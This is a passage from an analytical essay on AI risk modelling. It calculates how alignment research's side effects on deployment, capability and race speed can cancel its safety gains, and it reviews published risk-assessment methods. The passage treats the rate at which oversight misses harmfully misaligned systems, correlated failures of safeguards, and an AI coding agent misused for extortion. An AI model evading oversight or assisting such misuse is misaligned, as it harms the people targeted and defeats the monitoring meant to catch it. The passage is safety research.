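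For a change as large as halving m, the analyst should use the full model. In direction A, the misalignment path shrinks to 0.8 × 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.48 of the old total risk, and the misuse path grows to 0.2 × 1.2 = 0.24. The sum is 0.72, so risk is 28 per cent lower if N stays at 1,000. N can then rise by about 39 per cent (1/0.72 ≈ 1.39) before risk returns to its old level. The table repeats the calculation for other rises in h and s.

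| Rise in h and s when m halves | Change in risk if N stays at 1,000 | Rise in N that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | −40% | 67% |
| 10% | −34% | 52% |
| 20% (direction A) | −28% | 39% |
| 40% | −16% | 19% |
| 67% | 0 | 0 |

Direction B, the oversight work that cuts d by 30 per cent, would lose its benefit if N rose by 32 per cent. The limit for A is slightly higher, at 39 per cent. B is the safer choice only because it is expected to raise N by 5 per cent, while A is expected to raise it by 50 per cent.

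### When something limits deployment

If regulation, a shortage of computing power or a lack of trained supervisors kept N at 1,000, direction A would be a better investment than B, cutting risk by 28 per cent instead of 24. Without such a limit, A is better only if it raises N by less than about 11 per cent, assuming that B still raises N by 5 per cent. The value of the same research direction therefore depends on whether anything limits deployment, so a funder needs to know about the market and the law as well as the technique.

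A cap on the expected number of harmfully misaligned systems in use, N·m, may not limit total risk. Suppose a regulator caps this number at its present level of ten. When m halves, developers may double N. The risk from misalignment then stays the same and the risk from misuse doubles, so total risk rises by 20 per cent even if h and s don't change. A cap on N or on total risk would avoid this.

A deployment limit is also worth more once the research exists. Under direction A, holding N at 1,000 instead of 1,500 prevents 0.00045 expected catastrophes a year, more than a third of the original risk. A funder who can support both the research and the limit should therefore assess them together.

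### Pricing a month of acceleration

Some research has its main side effect on timing. Gan's model of competing labs can be used to estimate the size of this effect, although Gan does not estimate it for individual findings, and the arithmetic here takes only its inputs from Gan's scenario.

In that scenario, the 75 per cent probability of catastrophe at full speed corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 1.39. Suppose a research finding shortens the 18-month takeoff period by one month. This adds about 0.083 to the cumulative hazard and raises the probability of catastrophe to 77 per cent.

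The same finding might also add to safety knowledge, and x units of knowledge multiply the hazard by e^(−x). To break even, x has to satisfy

(1.39 + 0.083) × e^(−x) = 1.39

which gives x ≈ 0.06, if the knowledge is available from the start. Labs gain 0.086 units a month from safety research at the baseline rate, so the finding must be worth roughly three weeks of ordinary safety learning.

The answer changes less than might be expected when the scenario changes.

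| Scenario | Cumulative hazard | Added by one month's acceleration | Safety knowledge needed | Time to learn it at the baseline rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% risk, 18 months | 1.39 | 0.083 | 0.058 | About three weeks |
| 75% risk, 36 months | 1.39 | 0.104 | 0.072 | Almost four weeks |
| 25% risk, 18 months | 0.29 | 0.017 | 0.057 | About three weeks |

In the last row, a month adds far less hazard, but each unit of safety knowledge also removes less, so the exchange rate hardly changes. Someone who thinks catastrophe is unlikely can therefore use nearly the same break-even figure as a pessimist, provided both accept the rest of the model.

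The requirement of three weeks' worth of knowledge depends on several assumptions. If the knowledge arrived only for the second half of the capability scale, roughly the last three months, it would come too late to reduce a quarter of the hazard, and the finding would need to supply about four weeks' worth. If only one of the three labs sped up, the added hazard would be a third as large, and one week's worth of knowledge shared with all three would offset it. Labs might also respond to the safety gain by racing faster. In Gan's runs with more productive safety research, this response cancelled about 30 per cent of the gain. A similar response here would raise the requirement to a little over four weeks.

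The figure of 0.083 is the difference between two effects. Arriving a month earlier with less safety knowledge adds about 0.108 to the hazard, while spending one month fewer with dangerous systems removes about 0.026. (The published figures are rounded.) If the takeoff period lasted only nine months, the second effect would grow to 0.064, and acceleration would add about half as much to the hazard overall. The calculation also assumes that the finding speeds up research as extra computing would. A finding that sped up only the last and most dangerous stage could change the hazard by quite a different amount.

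### What published models can already do

No published risk model that deals with AI needs to start from zero on side effects, because several already let more than one parameter move. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe a method from the research organisation SaferAI that splits the risk of an attack into four factors:

yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

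Risk modelers first estimate each factor for a world with little or no AI. Experts then judge how each factor would change if attackers had an AI system with a given score on a benchmark, such as a set of hacking tasks. The experts give a most likely value and a confidence interval, discuss their disagreements and revise their answers. A computer then draws thousands of random combinations of values from these ranges to produce a distribution of yearly harm.

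This structure suits the capability channel because an alignment technique that raised a model's benchmark score could raise all four factors together. If each rose by 5 per cent, yearly harm would rise by 22 per cent. An analyst who looked only at the probability of success would miss this.

But effects run only from capability to harm. If a safeguard makes attacks less likely to succeed, the four factors don't account for a developer releasing the system more widely in response. An analyst could add that feedback by making the number of attackers with access depend on how widely developers release the system, and making release depend on the system's measured failure rate. In the illustrative model, N depends on m in the same way.

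*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) describes a second method, which covers more kinds of harm in less detail. Assessors examine an AI system's capabilities, its specialist knowledge, its tools and access, and the parts of society it could affect. In "bottleneck analysis", they raise one of these aspects to its highest plausible level and hold the others constant, much as RAW does with a failure probability. They then check pairs of aspects to see whether one enables or amplifies the other. They also use "propagation operators" to trace how harm builds up or spreads through society.

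The pairwise step could catch a side effect that the bottleneck step misses. However, the method rates likelihood and severity in broad bands, often a factor of ten wide, because the evidence rarely supports narrower ones. Direction A's 8 per cent rise in risk and direction B's 20 per cent fall would usually land in the same band, so the bands are better for finding large dangers than for choosing between two research grants.

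Some models treat safeguards more simply. *Belief at Risk* (2026) multiplies a system's original risk by the fraction that its controls fail to remove, so controls that are 80 per cent effective leave 20 per cent of the risk. This calculation is correct if the amount of use stays fixed. If the controls led a company to use the system five times as much, the total risk would return to its original level.

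### Bayesian networks and feedback

A Bayesian network represents each uncertain quantity as a node and uses arrows to show which nodes influence others. Each node has a table of probabilities that depends on the nodes pointing to it. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes using such networks to decide when an AI system's cyber risk becomes intolerable. In its phishing example, the growth in AI-written attacks may depend on which tools criminals can get and how well existing filters work. An analyst can enter a hypothetical change in one node and see how the probabilities at other nodes change, or estimate which defence would reduce risk the most.

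To calculate net risk, the analyst has to distinguish observing a low failure rate from causing one. Developers with a low m may also be careful about oversight, so a network fitted to past data could predict a low d wherever m is low. But a published technique that lowers m for everyone does not make careless developers careful. The computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal methods handle this by removing the arrows that lead into m, setting m to its new value, and following only the arrows that lead out of it.

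The feedback itself causes a technical problem. Standard Bayesian networks cannot contain loops, and here m affects N, which can affect d, which can in turn affect how much developers spend on keeping m low. The usual solution is to give each year its own nodes. For example, suppose m halves in the first year, N rises to 1,500 in the second, and in the third the overworked supervisors miss 12 per cent of misalignments instead of 10:

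| Year | N | m | d | Yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the research | 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.00125 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.005 | 0.1 | 0.00075 |
| 2 | 1,500 | 0.005 | 0.1 | 0.001125 |
| 3 | 1,500 | 0.005 | 0.12 | 0.001275 |

Over the three years, the research prevents 16 per cent of the expected catastrophes, but by the third year the yearly risk is slightly above its old level. An estimate of the risk in a single year would show either a decrease or an increase, depending on the year.

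In their paper on the 2026 expert workshop, Jackson and colleagues conclude that current methods cannot handle the number of variables in AI risk or the "dynamic interactions" between them. Most models describe one likely route to harm against a defender who doesn't adapt. They think modelers could add feedback with dated nodes or response functions, but warn that this greatly increases the number of uncertain parameters. The number of pairs that might be correlated also rises, from 10 with five parameters to 45 with ten. The alternatives are to keep the model static and update it often, or to simulate many individual attackers and defenders. The workshop's examples concern attackers and defenders who adapt to each other, but modelers would need the same methods for developers who deploy more because their systems have become safer.

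### Evidence for the slopes

The best data so far on how AI capability changes the misuse parameters come from research on cyberattacks. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied SaferAI's method to nine kinds of attack. For seven of them, they estimated a higher risk with the best AI systems of the time than without AI. All four factors contributed to the increase, and none dominated across the nine. The numbers are estimates by experts and by language models playing the part of experts, not measurements of attacks, and the researchers advise against using the exact figures for decisions.

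Real incidents show that the effect exists but not how strong it is. Jackson and Raman's phishing paper, citing Anthropic's investigators, describes a criminal with limited technical skill who used an AI coding agent to extort money from 17 organisations in a month in early 2025. Nobody knows how many organisations the criminal would have attacked without AI, or whether a less obedient model would have been much less useful.

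Controlled trials can measure part of this. In an uplift study, researchers give novices access to a model, set them a hacking challenge and measure how much the model helps. To estimate the elasticity of s, researchers could randomly assign participants to two versions of the same model, one with a particular kind of alignment training and one without it. The difference between the two groups' results would measure the effect of the training, though only for tasks that are safe to set.

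*A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) multiplies scores for several risk-related behaviours into a single score for loss of control. In contained simulations, it found a correlation of 0.57 across models and scenarios. This suggests that the score measures something real, but the correlation is too weak to establish how much the risk changes with the score. The risk also varied with a model's reasoning capability. Testing one model before and after alignment training could show whether the training only lowers the score directly or also changes it by improving the model's reasoning.

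There is even less evidence for deployment. Gan's model implies a slope for speed, but it comes from the model's assumptions rather than from observation. When safety research becomes 25 per cent more productive in the model, cumulative hazard would fall by 28 per cent at an unchanged speed, and the labs shorten the takeoff period from 18 months to about 17, an elasticity of roughly 0.2.

### Are the elasticities just guesses?

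Most of the inputs are guesses, and the guesses that matter most are the least reliable. When nine cybersecurity experts estimated AI's effects for SaferAI's report, they disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. N is a quantity, and it has the largest weight in the break-even condition. An elaborate calculation built on such inputs can look more reliable than an admission that the net effect is unknown.

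However, leaving out a side effect is also a guess, because it sets the elasticity to zero. Wisakanto and colleagues defend their broad approach on similar grounds, preferring "a mediocre answer to the right question" to a precise answer to the wrong one. Comparing a side effect with its break-even point is also easier than forecasting its size. An analyst can judge that direction B is unlikely to raise deployment by as much as 32 per cent without knowing how large the rise will be. For direction A, reasonable people could put the rise in N above or below 39 per cent, so the sign of the net effect is unknown.

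Explicit numbers also make mistakes easier to find. Murray and Barrett's methodology paper points out that if a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and none appears, reviewers know the model is wrong somewhere. Similarly, a forecast that deployments will rise by 20 per cent can be proven wrong, while a warning that they may rise "significantly" is too vague to test. Two models with very different totals may still rank the same options in the same order, and the workshop's participants thought this agreement could matter more for decisions than accurate totals.

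### Counting the same effect twice

Double counting can distort an estimate as much as a lack of knowledge can, though it is easier to correct. Suppose an analyst estimates that direction A will raise N by 50 per cent, including customers attracted by better performance, and then adds a further 15 per cent for "capability". Direction A then appears to raise risk by 24 per cent instead of 8. Likewise, an analyst who has already moved the dangerous values of h and s from 2030 to 2029 should not also add the risk from a year's acceleration.

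The remedy is to estimate each parameter's value with and without the research. Capability, deployment and race pressure help explain these estimates, but they should not be added to N as separate terms.

A related error is to treat parameters as independent when they depend on each other. Touzet and colleagues reviewed AI risk modelling and found that published estimates tend to overlook such dependencies. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, show how much they can matter. Ten safeguards that each fail 10 per cent of the time would all fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures were independent, but 10 per cent of the time if they always failed in the same cases. Dung and Mai compare seven alignment techniques and tentatively conclude that many of their weaknesses are shared.

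In the illustrative model, this could erase the benefit of halving m even if capability and deployment don't increase. At the baseline, ten systems in every 1,000 are harmfully misaligned and oversight misses one of them. Suppose training fixes five, all among the nine that oversight would have caught. Then m halves, but d doubles because oversight now misses one in five instead of one in ten. Their product, m·d, is unchanged, and so is the risk. An analyst who kept d at 0.1 would report a 40 per cent fall in risk.

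### Responsibility for what rivals do

The calculation is meant to predict what will happen if the research goes ahead, so it includes the extra risks a rival company takes when it uses a safety technique as an excuse. A researcher might object that the rival is to blame for those risks. That may well be right, but someone deciding whether to fund the research would still want to know about them.

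If researchers count it as a benefit that other companies will adopt their method and become safer, then to be consistent they must also count the extra systems those companies deploy. An analyst can report two figures, one for the developer that funds the work and another that includes everyone's response.

It is difficult to predict how rival labs will respond when one lab slows down. In Gan's model with three labs, if one lab slows slightly, its rivals slow too when the prize for commercial leadership is worth more than three times what each lab keeps regardless of who wins. When the prize is smaller, they speed up. A reasonable analysis would try both cases.

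### Could netting justify withholding safety work?

The most serious practical danger of calculating a net effect is probably misuse. A company that wants to spend less on alignment could argue that the research only encourages deployment, and choose elasticities that support that claim. Critics would struggle to prove the company wrong because the side effects are hard to measure.

Before giving up the benefit of a research direction, it is worth looking for ways to change its side effects. Limiting deployment turns direction A from an 8 per cent rise in risk into a 28 per cent fall, whereas abandoning the research only avoids the rise. Withholding a result may also achieve little if another team would soon publish it. R includes only catastrophes, so a method that slightly raises it might still be worth having for the ordinary errors it prevents or the benefits of wider use.

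It would also help if funders set a demanding standard of evidence, such as declining safety work only if it raised risk across most of the plausible range. Direction A's range of −37 to +15 per cent would not meet that standard. However, a researcher can publish later but cannot take a publication back, so a short delay may do little harm when a result's benefits and risks look nearly equal and the deployment rule is only months away.

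### Favourable side effects

The procedure includes every parameter that the research could change, and some of those changes will reduce risk. If direction A's more capable systems also helped with oversight, an 11 per cent fall in d would cancel the net increase in risk, and a 20 per cent fall would leave total risk 6 per cent below the baseline. An analyst who counted only harmful side effects would reject the work even if it reduced total risk.

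Research tools can have the same kind of benefit. Dung and Mai discuss Scientist AI, a proposed system that would explain observations and answer questions without pursuing goals of its own. It might speed up safety research and act as a check on other AI systems. In Gan's scenario, a finding that shortened the takeoff period by a month would roughly offset that harm if it also made safety research 5 per cent more productive from the start. After 14 months, just before the most dangerous stretch, the extra learning would come to about 0.06 units.

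Analysts should scrutinize these benefits as closely as the harms. Almost any capability advance might help safety researchers, and developers have an incentive to say so. Analysts should ask how much d would fall, how soon, and whether the tools would have arrived anyway.
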